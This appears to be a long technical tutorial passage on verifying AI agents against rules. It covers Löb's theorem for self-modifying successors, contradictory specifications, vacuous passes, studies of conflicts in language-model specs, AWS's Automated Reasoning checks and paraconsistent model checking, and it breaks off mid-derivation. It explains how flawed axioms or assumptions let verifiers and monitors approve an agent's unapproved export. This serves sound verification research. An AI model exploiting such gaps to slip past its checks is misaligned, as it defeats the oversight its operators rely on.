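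Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons, which must be consistent and contain at least basic arithmetic. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about provability: if T proves φ, it also proves □φ (necessitation); □ distributes over →; and T proves □φ → □□φ. It also uses a sentence that refers to its own provability, which arithmetic can express.

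1. □φ → φ (the assumption)
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) (the choice of ψ)
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) (from 2, by necessitation and distribution)
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) (from 3, by distribution)
5. □ψ → □□ψ (the third fact)
6. □ψ → □φ (from 4 and 5)
7. □ψ → φ (from 6 and 1)
8. ψ (from 7 and 2)
9. □ψ (from 8, by necessitation)
10. φ (from 7 and 9)

If T contained the general principle that whatever T proves is true (□φ → φ for every φ), the theorem would yield every φ, including contradictions, so T would be inconsistent. None of the ten lines uses explosion, so a paraconsistent logic doesn't avoid this result merely by blocking explosion. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust its own proofs of a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

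For the customer-data agent, let φ be "export number 512 breaks no rule". The new version will carry out this export only if T proves φ, and the old version can show this. To conclude that the export is safe, the old version also needs □φ → φ, but by Löb's theorem it can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ. It would have to work out every decision its successor might face in advance, which removes most of the point of having a more capable successor. The same difficulty arises whether the agent builds a second agent or rewrites its own code.

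Ahrenbach extends the result to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. S5 contains the truth axiom, Kᵢ φ → φ, so if an agent can form sentences like ψ about its own knowledge, it knows everything. KD45 fails because of axiom D, under which the agent does not believe a contradiction. By necessitation the agent believes this about itself, and by Löb's theorem it then does believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach concludes that S5 and KD45 are unsuitable for agents with human-like powers of reflection, and he proposes two logics with weaker axioms. Simply dropping the truth axiom would allow an agent to "know" something false.

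Ahrenbach's argument doesn't affect MCMAS, because its formulas cannot express ψ. He replies to this kind of defence that many of these logics do contain self-reference, because they define common knowledge of φ as "φ is true, and everybody knows this very sentence". But that definition only includes the claim that everybody knows the sentence, whereas ψ has the form "if this sentence is provable, then ...". Raimondi and Lomuscio check models that satisfy S5 and include common knowledge, so S5 with common knowledge must be consistent.

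### Ways round the theorem

The simplest remedy is to let each agent use a weaker theory than its predecessor. A theory can include the principle that a weaker one is sound, so the first agent can trust the second, and the second can trust a third. But each agent can prove less than the one before, and a sequence that starts a fixed number of levels above the weakest theory eventually reaches it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. Löb's theorem still applies to every agent, so none can adopt the general principle that its own theory is sound.

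Other researchers give up the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their goals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of revising its choice after each observation. However, the guarantee concerns expected results and depends on the agent's probabilities. Proofs about the outside world have a similar weakness, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues, because they rely on assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments might be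 able to trust itself, but nobody yet knows in detail how such a system would work.

The most practical remedy is to restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes letting the second agent think but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. If the new version has to submit an actual proof that export 512 is safe, the old version can check the proof line by line and does not have to assume that everything T proves is true. Soteria's check of plans already has this structure. The checker has to approve every action or plan, which takes time, and the agent may not replace the checker. When the checker needs an upgrade, people have to verify the new one from outside, and they can use a stronger theory than the one it implements.

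## What contradictions do to a verification result

Even a sound checker can return a worthless result if someone gives it contradictory material. The effect depends on where the contradiction lies.

| Location | What the verifier reports | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Required properties | Every agent fails at least one | Test whether any trace, or any agent, can satisfy them all |
| Assumptions about the world | Every property passes | Test the assumptions alone, then test for vacuity |
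| The agent's own beliefs or rules | Depends on how the agent decides | Test whether the agent can derive both a statement and its negation |
| The verifier's axioms | Every statement about every agent has a proof | Try to prove a falsehood, or find a model of the axioms |

### Requirements that no agent can meet

Suppose the company tests its reporting channel by adding a seventh rule that requires the agent to send the officer an incident notice in every session (F n). Rule 3 forbids a notice unless there has been an unapproved export, and rule 2 forbids unapproved exports, so no agent can satisfy all three. A model checker that tests an agent against these rules returns a counterexample showing that the agent breaks one of them, but it doesn't show that the rules conflict. When the team repairs that fault, the next check fails on a different rule.

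A satisfiability check finds the contradiction without an agent. The tool joins the formulas with ∧ and searches for a trace that satisfies the result. If there is none, many solvers also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is already contradictory. A tool can shrink the core by removing each formula in turn and putting it back only if the remaining formulas are consistent. For the customer-data agent, this removes rules 1, 4 and 6 and leaves F n, ¬n W u and G ¬u. Any two of these are consistent, so a search for conflicting pairs would miss the conflict. The core doesn't determine which rule to change. The rulebook may also contain other conflicts, so the team has to repeat the check after each repair.

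Rules 4 and 6 pass this test, as they passed ContrAgent's. To expose their conflict, the specifier has to add F u and leave out rule 2. The core then consists of F u and rules 4 and 6. If she keeps rule 2, the solver may return a core of only rule 2 and F u, from which she learns nothing new.

A satisfiable specification may still be impossible for any agent to guarantee, because a trace also depends on customers, managers and other software. A specification is realizable if some agent can satisfy it whatever its environment does. The stricter version of rule 1, ¬r U a, is satisfiable but not realizable, since no agent can satisfy it if the customer never authenticates. Rules 4 and 6 are realizable as long as the agent controls all exports, because it can refrain from exporting. If another program can also export data without approval, the rules become unrealizable, because a single unapproved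 export by that program violates them. Testing realizability takes much more computation than testing satisfiability. For LTL, realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete and satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, so many realizability tools accept only a restricted class of formulas.

### Contradictions in model specifications

These tests need formulas, but AI companies write the specifications for their language models in ordinary language. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in specifications by comparing how models behave. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models express in use, and had language models write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between the two. Twelve models answered them, and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value,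 from 0 to 6. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The method assumes that models trained on a clear specification will answer alike, so disagreement suggests a contradiction or an ambiguity.

To test this, they had three language models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges flagged all five models' answers on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement to 9.7% in the highest. One recurring conflict was between the principle of assuming good intentions and the safety restrictions, when a request could serve either legitimate research or harm.

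These figures depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. In a blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues concede that models can also differ because of their training data and methods. Models can also agree even where there is a problem in the specification. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec also calls for presenting views from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

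Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examine the text of the specification instead. Their tool, VeriSpec, treats two rules as inconsistent if:

- they have the same authority level;
- both apply in some feasible situation;
- no response in that situation can satisfy both;
- the surrounding text, including its examples and exceptions, does not resolve the conflict.

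Rules 4 and 6 meet this definition. VeriSpec works in three steps.

1. A coding agent splits the specification into rules in ordinary language. Each has a condition, a required behaviour, an authority level and the context needed to interpret it.
2. The tool groups related rules at the same authority level, which avoids checking more than 80,000 pairs.
3. Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times. For each report, it must describe a concrete situation and argue that no response satisfies both rules and that the context does not help.

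VeriSpec extracted 405 rules from the August 2026 release of the Model Spec and reported 13 inconsistencies. Two reviewers confirmed five of these by hand (38.5%), and Xie and colleagues reported them to OpenAI, which began internal discussions. In their main example, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a syntax error and wants only code in reply. One rule forbids changing anything the user didn't ask to change, and another requires code that runs. Fixing the error breaks the first rule and leaving it breaks the second, and the code-only reply gives the model no room to explain.

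Xie and colleagues keep the rules in ordinary language because they believe translation into a formal language loses the differences between "may", "must" and "should", as well as defaults and exceptions. This is a good argument against using propositional or temporal logic alone, but a weaker one against deontic and defeasible logics, which are designed to represent these distinctions. Their experiment doesn't settle the question, because all five methods they compare with VeriSpec also rely on language models.

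Two of VeriSpec's confirmed cases would have benefited from a formal notation. In one, the Model Spec requires only that code "typically" be executable. A specifier could write that requirement as a defeasible rule, and leaving the user's error in place might be a legitimate exception. In the other, a parent who has put a child at risk asks to hear that she is not a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery. The permission and the prohibition contradict each other in SDL, but no response can violate a permission. A response without flattery therefore complies with both rules, and the case doesn't meet VeriSpec's own definition.

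VeriSpec also shows the weakness of using a language model as a verifier. Eight of the 13 candidate conflicts it reported were wrong, even though the model had to support each with a situation and an argument. Those requirements did help, because when Xie and colleagues dropped them, the same model made 221 reports, of which three were right. The conflicts that the model misses are a more serious problem. The five passes reported the 13 candidates only 17 times in total, so at least nine appeared in just one pass, and a sixth pass might well have found more. Rules may therefore still conflict when VeriSpec reports nothing, whereas a solver that finds a set of formulas satisfiable has proved that those formulas are consistent. VeriSpec's definition of a conflict also covers only pairs of rules, so it would not include the three-rule conflict that F n creates.

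*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VERIMED, which combines the two approaches. It translates requirements for medical devices into formulas several times and compares the results. If the translations disagree, the original text may be ambiguous. An SMT solver then checks whether the assembled formulas are satisfiable. Some translation errors can still go undetected, since all the translations may contain the same mistake. VERIMED also does not yet cover temporal requirements.

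### Assumptions that exclude every run

Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent kept rule 2 in the session with the disputed export. An engineer models the session and enters both records as assumptions: the agent exports at step 5, and at that step it both holds and does not hold approval. A model checker searches for a run that meets the assumptions and breaks the rule. No run meets the assumptions, so the tool reports that rule 2 holds, a result called a vacuous pass. It would also verify F u, the claim that the agent made an unapproved export. The quickest test for this is to check a property and its negation under the same assumptions. If both pass, the assumptions have excluded every run.

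The fault is harder to find if the engineer turns the records into general assumptions. Suppose one log shows approval for every export and the other shows approval for none. As formulas, these are G(e → w) and G(e → ¬w), which are consistent because a run without exports satisfies both. The model checker discards every run that contains an export, and rule 2 passes on the others. The negation, F u, now fails, as it should, so checking it doesn't reveal the problem.

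Vacuity detection can reveal when a rule passes only because the assumptions exclude the cases it covers. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) calls a property vacuous if it contains a part that makes no difference to the result. If that part occurs only once, a tool can replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and repeat the check. Rule 2 is equivalent to G(e → w). Replacing w, the approval condition, with "false" gives G ¬e, which means that no export ever occurs. This also passes under the engineer's assumptions, so the engineer can see that approval made no difference because the assumptions exclude all exports.

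Gurfinkel and Chechik cite IBM researchers who reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The IBM researchers said such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar fault in code that checks agents' work, with 47 checks in the paper's own catalogue passing when the thing to be checked was missing.

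IBM's finding doesn't carry over to contrary-to-duty obligations. Any agent that obeys rule 2 passes rule 4 vacuously. The company wants this outcome, but it leaves rule 4 untested. The engineer can predict the vacuous pass before any agent exists. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) cites a result that a specification passes vacuously in every system that satisfies it if and only if it is equivalent to certain altered versions of itself. Rules 2 and 4 together still allow the same runs if "false" replaces the notice in rule 4.

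If unapproved exports occur in a model, a tool can look for an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the formula non-vacuously. For rule 4, this would be a run with an unapproved export and a notice within three steps. *LASA* (2025) states that deciding whether an LTL formula has such a witness is PSPACE-complete, like LTL satisfiability.

Replacing parts of a formula is less reliable when a letter occurs more than once. Under the original definition, the formula "if p holds now, it holds at the next step" can change from vacuous to non-vacuous when someone adds an unrelated letter to the model. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition that avoids this. Testing for vacuous passes under their definition is no harder than model checking for formulas that quantify only over all paths, which include the LTL versions of the customer-data rules. For CTL in general, it is EXPTIME-complete.

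A failure can be vacuous too. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so replacing the approval condition in Kekatos and colleagues' rules with "false" would not have changed the verdicts.

### An agent with contradictory beliefs

Now suppose the agent stores both records, so its beliefs include w and ¬w. The consequences depend on how it decides what to do.

A classical inference engine allows an export if it can prove that the export is permitted. If its premises include both w and ¬w, it can prove anything (explosion), so it can allow an export of any file to anyone. It could also prove that the same export is forbidden, but the program may never test for that. A verifier that checks whether the agent exports only what its engine has proved permitted would pass the agent. The program should also try to prove that the export is forbidden, and block it if both proofs succeed.

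A rule engine without explosion derives "permit" from w and "forbid" from ¬w, but it derives nothing about unrelated exports from the contradiction. It still has two verdicts, so it needs a tie-break. The specifier can set a priority between the rules or have the engine refuse whenever they conflict. Some engines apply the first rule that matches, so reordering the rules can change the decision. The verifier's model has to include the tie-break, or the result may not apply to the running agent.

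Contradictory beliefs can also make verification results for BDI agents misleading. The property G(e → Bᵢ w), which requires agent i to believe w whenever e holds, still passes if the agent believes both w and ¬w. The designer should also check G ¬(Bᵢ w ∧ Bᵢ ¬w), which rules out holding both beliefs. Alternatively, a four-valued logic could record w as both true and false.

An agent built on a language model may write in its reasoning that the approval is valid and, two lines later, that it has expired. The agent doesn't act by proving theorems, so it may then export or not. The contradiction doesn't affect a monitor that reads only the tool calls and the approval register. But if a language model supplies the monitor's truth values, for example by reading the conversation to decide whether w holds, contradictions can affect the verdict. The formula is still exact, but w may be true at one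 call and false at the next even though the approval hasn't changed.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measured how often 12 language models contradict themselves. In one test, they went through every ordered pair from lists of 20 dated items and asked which item came first. Consistent answers put the whole list in a single order. The score estimates how many answers someone would have to discard to leave such an order, as a percentage of the number of pairs. The table shows five of the models.

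| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

These scores are upper bounds, because the exact minimum takes too long to compute. They date from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Reports from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, still varied between passes in VeriSpec, but that variation measures whether a model repeats its findings, not whether its answers contradict one another. Lin and colleagues also tested family relationships, where o4-mini scored 1.96% and DeepSeek-R1 9.80%. Those scores count wrong answers rather than contradictions, so a consistently wrong model would also score badly.

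These scores show that a model can give incompatible answers to closely related questions, which is another reason for a monitor to take w from the register. They don't measure how likely a model is to misjudge an approval.

### Contradictory axioms

A verifier also relies on axioms that stay the same across checks, such as tool descriptions and the axioms of the logic. Suppose one axiom, from a tool's documentation, is that every export has approval, and another, from the operations manual, is that a backup program exports data every night without approval. From this contradiction, a classical theorem prover can prove any statement about any agent. A second program that checks the proof won't find an error, since every step is valid.

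A team can check for contradictory axioms by having the prover try to prove something false, such as 0 = 1. If it succeeds, the axioms are contradictory. If it fails, they may still be contradictory, since consistency is undecidable in first-order logic. Describing a situation in which all the axioms are true is more convincing evidence of consistency, because contradictory axioms can't all be true at once.

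The axioms of the logic can also complete a contradiction, as axiom D does in SDL when rules 4 and 6 conflict.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a checker that reports contradictions instead of drawing conclusions from them. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's policy, which language models first turn into formulas. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models translate the question and the answer into premises and claims at run time, and an SMT solver then compares these with the policy. The policy's rules thus serve as the solver's axioms. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* defines four possible results once the translation has succeeded.

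| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The claims follow from the premises and the rules |
| INVALID | The claims contradict the rules |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims are consistent with the rules but may leave some conditions unaddressed |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or the rules contradict each other, so the tool can't judge the claims |

AWS's example of contradictory premises is an employee who claims to work both full time and part time. If both records of the disputed export became premises, one would set w to true and the other to false, so the result would also be IMPOSSIBLE. To find the cause, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends looking for a variable with contradictory values in the translated premises. If there is none, the contradiction is in the policy, and the result lists the conflicting rules. The service also flags such rules in the quality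 report it generates each time it builds a policy.

AWS advises applications to ask the user to clarify contradictory input, but a customer can't settle which of the company's records is right. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the checks return findings and do not block anything, so the application has to act on the result. A program that blocks only INVALID answers would let the disputed export go ahead.

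Conflicting rules produce the result IMPOSSIBLE only if the premises trigger both rules. Suppose the policy contains u → n and u → ¬n, the propositional versions of rules 4 and 6. A question that mentions an unapproved export (u) would get IMPOSSIBLE. But if the only premise is that the agent exported (e), and the answer claims that it had approval (w), the result is different. The two rules together entail ¬u, and ¬u and e entail w, so the claim is VALID by AWS's definition. The disputed claim of approval would therefore pass verification because the two duties conflict, unless someone had read the quality report and repaired the policy.

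Repairing a contradiction also needs care. In AWS's example, one rule makes all full-time employees eligible for leave, and another makes everyone with six months' service or less ineligible. AWS suggests merging them into one rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months' service eligible. This removes the contradiction, but also the statement that newer employees are ineligible. If a chatbot then told a full-time employee with three months' service that she could take leave, the result would be SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. Narrowing the first rule and keeping the second avoids this.

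## Paraconsistent logic: reasoning from contradictory information

A team can repair a contradiction only if somebody knows which side is wrong. Nobody yet knows which record of the disputed export to trust, but the company still has to decide what the agent may do and what the audit should report. Large software projects have the same problem. According to *Automated Paraconsistent Reasoning via Model Checking*, resolving every inconsistency in a large set of models is often infeasible, which limits the use of tools based on classical logic. A paraconsistent logic lets a verifier work with both records, because w and ¬w together do not entail every other statement.

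### Four truth values

Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed the best-known paraconsistent logic in the 1970s. Belnap wanted a computer to collect information from several sources without first making them agree. Easterbrook and Chechik's *A Framework for Multi-Valued Reasoning over Inconsistent Viewpoints* summarises his starting point, which is that the sources may have affirmed any given statement, denied it, done both or done neither. The logic has a truth value for each case, and it treats evidence for a statement separately from evidence against it.

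- Evidence for ¬φ is evidence against φ, and evidence against ¬φ is evidence for φ.
- There is evidence for φ ∧ ψ if there is evidence for each part, and evidence against it if there is evidence against at least one part.
- There is evidence for φ ∨ ψ if there is evidence for at least one part, and evidence against it if there is evidence against each part.

These clauses determine the tables.

| φ | ¬φ |
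|---|---|
| true | false |
| both | both |
| neither | neither |
| false | true |

| ∧ | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

| ∨ | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true | true |
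| **both** | true | both | true | both |
| **neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **false** | true | both | neither | false |

The least obvious entry is that "both" ∧ "neither" is false. The evidence against the first part also counts against the conjunction, and nothing supports the conjunction because there is no evidence for the second part.

Premises entail a conclusion if there is evidence for the conclusion whenever there is evidence for every premise. The values "true" and "both" therefore count as acceptable. The proof of explosion fails, for example, when w is "both" and a (the customer had authenticated) is false.

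1. w has evidence for it.
2. ¬w has evidence for it.
3. w ∨ a has evidence for it, because w does.
4. a has none.

The fourth step is disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "w or a" and "not w" to a. It works in classical logic because "not w" rules out w, but here both can hold, so the evidence for "w or a" may come entirely from w.

### The disputed export

Suppose w is "both" and e is true, because the data certainly left the company. Then ¬w is "both", and so are u (which is e ∧ ¬w) and ¬u. Rule 2, G ¬u, is equivalent to the conjunction of ¬u over all the steps of the run. If ¬u is true at every other step, the formula is "both", so the agent has both satisfied and violated rule 2.

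That accurately summarizes the two records and does not affect the verdicts on unrelated rules. But a program that controls exports must either allow or block each one. A cautious company could allow an export only if w is exactly "true", and send the officer a notice whenever there is evidence for u. The second policy is a problem because there is also evidence against u, and rule 3 forbids a notice if there was no unapproved export. If evidence is enough to trigger a rule, rules 3 and 4 both apply, and the agent cannot both send the notice and withhold it. The factual dispute then becomes a norm conflict, even without rule 6, and somebody has to decide whether it would be worse to send the notice wrongly or to withhold it wrongly.

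### Lost inferences and tolerated errors

Giving up disjunctive syllogism is a serious drawback because people use it constantly. Suppose that, according to the approval register, either the manager or her deputy approved an export (p ∨ q), and that, according to the manager's log, she did not (¬p). People would normally conclude that the deputy did (q). The four-valued logic doesn't permit this inference, because another record might still support p.

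Modus ponens also fails if u → n abbreviates ¬u ∨ n, because inferring n from u and u → n is then a form of disjunctive syllogism. When u is "both" and n is false because the agent sends no notice, ¬u ∨ n is "both", which counts as acceptable. An agent reasoning this way could accept both rule 4 and that there was an unapproved export, yet never conclude that it should tell the officer.

Tolerating contradictions can also hide mistakes. Suppose one of the two records is a typing error. A classical tool that finds the premises unsatisfiable can lead someone to the error, whereas a paraconsistent tool can keep running for months with w marked "both". The paraconsistent tool should at least list every statement with that value and the sources behind it.

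Defenders of paraconsistent logic reply that classical inference can be restored wherever the data are consistent. Logics of formal inconsistency, which grew out of Newton da Costa's work, add an operator ∘, where ∘p means that p behaves consistently. They derive q from p ∨ q, ¬p and ∘p. They also derive everything from p, ¬p and ∘p, so explosion returns if a specifier marks a contradictory statement as consistent. Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens introduced, instead treat statements as consistent unless the premises show otherwise. They therefore derive q from the two approval records and withdraw it if a later record supports p. When the premises are consistent, they yield the same conclusions as classical logic.

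The reply is convincing for everyday inference, but verification results under an adaptive logic are provisional. As with defeasible rules, a new record can remove a conclusion, so the team has to repeat its checks when the data change. Neither approach determines the value of w.

### Paraconsistent model checking with an ordinary checker

In *Logics and Translations for Inconsistency-tolerant Model Checking*, Kamide and Endo add a second negation, ∼, to LTL and CTL to form pLTL and pCTL. The label on a state may then contain a proposition w, its negation ∼w, both or neither. The usual negation remains, and ¬w means the label does not contain w. An existing model checker can handle the new formulas once they are translated.

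1. Move every ∼ inwards. For example, ∼∼φ becomes φ, ∼(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ∼φ ∨ ∼ψ, and ∼G φ becomes F ∼φ, where F means "eventually".
2. Once ∼ stands directly before a letter, replace the pair with a new letter, so that ∼w becomes w′.
3. Make the same replacement in the labels of the model.
4. Run the ordinary checker.

Rule 2, written with ∼ as its negation, is G ∼(e ∧ ∼w). This becomes G(e′ ∨ w), which means that at every step there is evidence that no data left or evidence of approval. The negation of rule 2 becomes F(e ∧ w′), which means that at some step data left and there is evidence that approval was missing. The disputed run satisfies both formulas. If the record supporting w turned out to be forged and someone deleted it, the run would satisfy only the second.

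Kamide and Endo prove that a paraconsistent model satisfies a formula exactly when the relabelled model satisfies the formula's translation. They give no running times, but the translation at most doubles the number of letters and hardly lengthens the formula, so a check should take about as long as usual unless the extra letters add many states.

pLTL also has an arrow that supports conditional reasoning. In pLTL, φ → ψ holds if there is evidence for ψ whenever there is evidence for φ, so rule 4 does require a notice after the disputed export. φ → ψ is false if there is evidence against ψ and none against φ. Since there is evidence against u, rule 4 has the value "neither" if the agent stays silent. Kamide and Endo describe a variant in which φ → ψ is false if there is evidence for φ and against ψ. An auditor would presumably prefer this variant, because under it the agent's silence violates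 rule 4.

Having two negations also invites mistakes, because explosion still holds for ¬. If an engineer enters the second record as ¬w instead of ∼w, no run meets the assumptions and the check again passes vacuously. Kamide and Kanbe's *Falsification-aware Semantics for CTL and Its Inconsistency-tolerant Subsystem* avoids this with a logic that has only one negation. The paper first describes ordinary CTL using labels that contain exactly one of p and ¬p for each letter p. Removing that condition gives the paper's inconsistency-tolerant logic, ICTL.

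Kamide and Endo's example of a patient undergoing medical examinations shows how easily a modeller can misuse the extra values. If doctors find a tumour and don't yet know whether it is malignant, the state's label contains both "healthy" and "∼healthy", and the formula EF(healthy ∧ ∼healthy) is true because such a state is reachable. But the doctors lack information, which Belnap's scheme would record as "neither". The same confusion would matter for approvals, because two conflicting records need to be investigated, while a missing one may only require asking the manager.

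### Merging models that disagree

The value "both" doesn't record which source supported a statement, but Easterbrook and Chechik's framework, XBel, does. It merges state machines that describe the same system differently, and its model checker, XChek, returns a degree of agreement for each CTL formula. With two sources there are four values, which we can write as yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes and no/no.

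Suppose the first log shows approval for the disputed export and the second shows none, so w is yes/no. Then rule 2 is also yes/no, because the agent kept it according to the first log and broke it according to the second. Suppose also that only the second log shows approval for another export. The statement that at least one of the two exports had approval is then yes/yes, because each log shows approval for one of them. In Belnap and Dunn's logic the statement is only "both", which doesn't show that it is true according to both logs.

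This gain comes from a different negation. In Easterbrook and Chechik's four-valued logic, negation turns yes/no into no/yes, so "w and not w" is always no/no. Explosion still holds, but a disagreement between logs never triggers it, because each log remains consistent in its own column. They note that making each mixed value its own negation instead would give Belnap and Dunn's table.

The main example merges two versions of a telephone that receives calls. In version 1, the user can put down the receiver during an incoming call without losing the connection. In version 2, putting it down always ends the call. The versions also disagree on whether a ringing phone counts as connected. To merge them, an analyst chooses a set of truth values, matches up the states and variables, and decides how to combine the values, including when only one version has a given variable. XChek produced the results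 for this example.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| A connected user can hang up | True in both versions |
| Hanging up always disconnects the user | True only in version 2 |
| No connection starts until the user picks up | True only in version 2 |
| Without a selected caller there is no connection | True in both versions |

The third result shows that the two designers meant different things by "connected", and Easterbrook and Chechik note that version 1's meaning would not work with typical billing. The last result is "true in both" because the analyst chose to treat an answer from one version as undisputed. Version 1 has no variable for the selected caller, so nobody could state the property for it. With the same setting, an approval present in one log but missing from the other would count as agreed. That would be dangerous for exports, so the analyst should choose a separate value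 for missing entries.

A merged model can also expose faults that neither part has alone. When Easterbrook and Chechik combined version 1 with a feature for making calls, they expected XChek to report a disagreement about whether hanging up always disconnects, since this holds for the calling feature but not for version 1. XChek returned "false" instead, because the combination had broken the calling feature as well.

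They give no running times for these examples. *Efficient Multiple-Valued Model-Checking Using Lattice Representations* (Chechik, Devereux and colleagues) gives a worst-case bound for earlier versions of the checker that grows with the number of truth values raised to the power 3n, where n is the number of letters. With four values, each additional letter multiplies the bound by 64, compared with 8 for two values. The improved version stores a property as a few ordinary sets of states. For two sources it needs two sets, each containing the states where one source supports the property. This works only if the truth values obey the distributive laws, which rules out some schemes with an "unknown" value. *Model Checking with Multi-Valued Logics* uses a related reduction to ordinary two-valued checking.

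The additional values still require extra time and space, as Andrade and Kameyama (2012) acknowledge in *Efficient Multi-Valued Bounded Model Checking for LTL over Quasi-Boolean Algebras*. XChek remained a research tool. According to the *xchek user manual*, it sometimes runs out of memory while computing a counterexample, and its developers recommend restarting it before loading a new model. A team with two logs could instead run a modern checker once on each, provided that both logs describe the whole system.

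### A language model as a source of evidence

Belnap's computer received its information from people. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) replaces those people with a language model. The paper extends work the group first published in 2025. Its "Belnap computer" sends the model one basic statement at a time and asks two separate questions about it.

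1. Can the model verify the statement?
2. Can it refute the statement?
3. The program asks each question several times, takes the majority answer, and combines the two answers into one of the four values. A further value covers replies that answer neither way, but none occurred in the main tests.
4. It stores the result permanently, so the statement cannot change its value during a proof.
5. A tableau prover, which searches for a model by breaking formulas into their parts, reasons over the stored values.

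The prover uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is stricter than Belnap and Dunn's. It also rejects the step from p to "p or q", so it blocks the proof of explosion one line earlier.

Allen and colleagues prove that the prover remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. The proof works because any assignment of values to basic statements could be a set of the model's stored answers, so the same inferences remain valid. The theorem therefore guarantees that the prover reasons correctly from the answers, but not that the answers are right.

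They tested the answers on 400 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 400 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Half the proposed answers were correct. The table gives results for the three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick), scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives correct and incorrect items equal weight.

| Benchmark | One true-or-false question | Verify and refute separately | Items with a definite verdict |
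|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| SimpleQA | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |

The comparison is biased toward the new method because the single question had to produce a verdict on every item, whereas the pair of questions counted only when the answers gave a definite verdict. Part of the improvement may therefore come from skipping hard items. A program could also do this with the single question, by discarding answers on which repeated samples disagree. With these models, the two questions took almost three times as long as the single question and used about twice as many tokens.

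The models verified and refuted the same item about 30% of the time. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, this happened for 59.0% of items with the GPT models and 19.6% with the Claude models, so "both" often reflects the model's tendencies more than a dispute about the subject. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and their rates may differ.

In a second test, Allen and colleagues built a medical knowledge base from 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately wrong, such as one that makes all benzodiazepines non-addictive. The program derived 712 more statements, for a total of 940. GPT-4o contradicted 92 of the 940, including the claim that each of 25 opioids is non-addictive. The prover found the whole set satisfiable despite the contradictions. The run took 760 seconds. Deriving the statements took 0.006 seconds, and calls to the language model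 took almost all the rest.

A classical prover given both the rules and GPT-4o's answers could have derived any statement. But a simple program that compared each statement with GPT-4o's answer would have found the same 92 disagreements, so the test doesn't show how much the logic contributed. Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning and a full error analysis to later work.

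For the customer-data agent, the two questions are better answered from the company's records than by a language model. As Allen and colleagues explain, a model has no basis for judging a statement about an entity it has no information about, and should return "neither". Approval number 512 is such an entity. Allen and colleagues suggest retrieving relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, but if a program can retrieve the two approval records, it can usually read w from them directly.

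### Deontic explosion

A dispute about approval has the form w ∧ ¬w. Rules 4 and 6 create a different kind of conflict, On ∧ O¬n, in which neither obligation is the negation of the other. This conflict still leads to explosion in classical deontic logic. Let ψ be any statement, such as "the agent deletes its logs", and suppose an unapproved export has taken place.

1. On (rule 4)
2. O¬n (rule 6)
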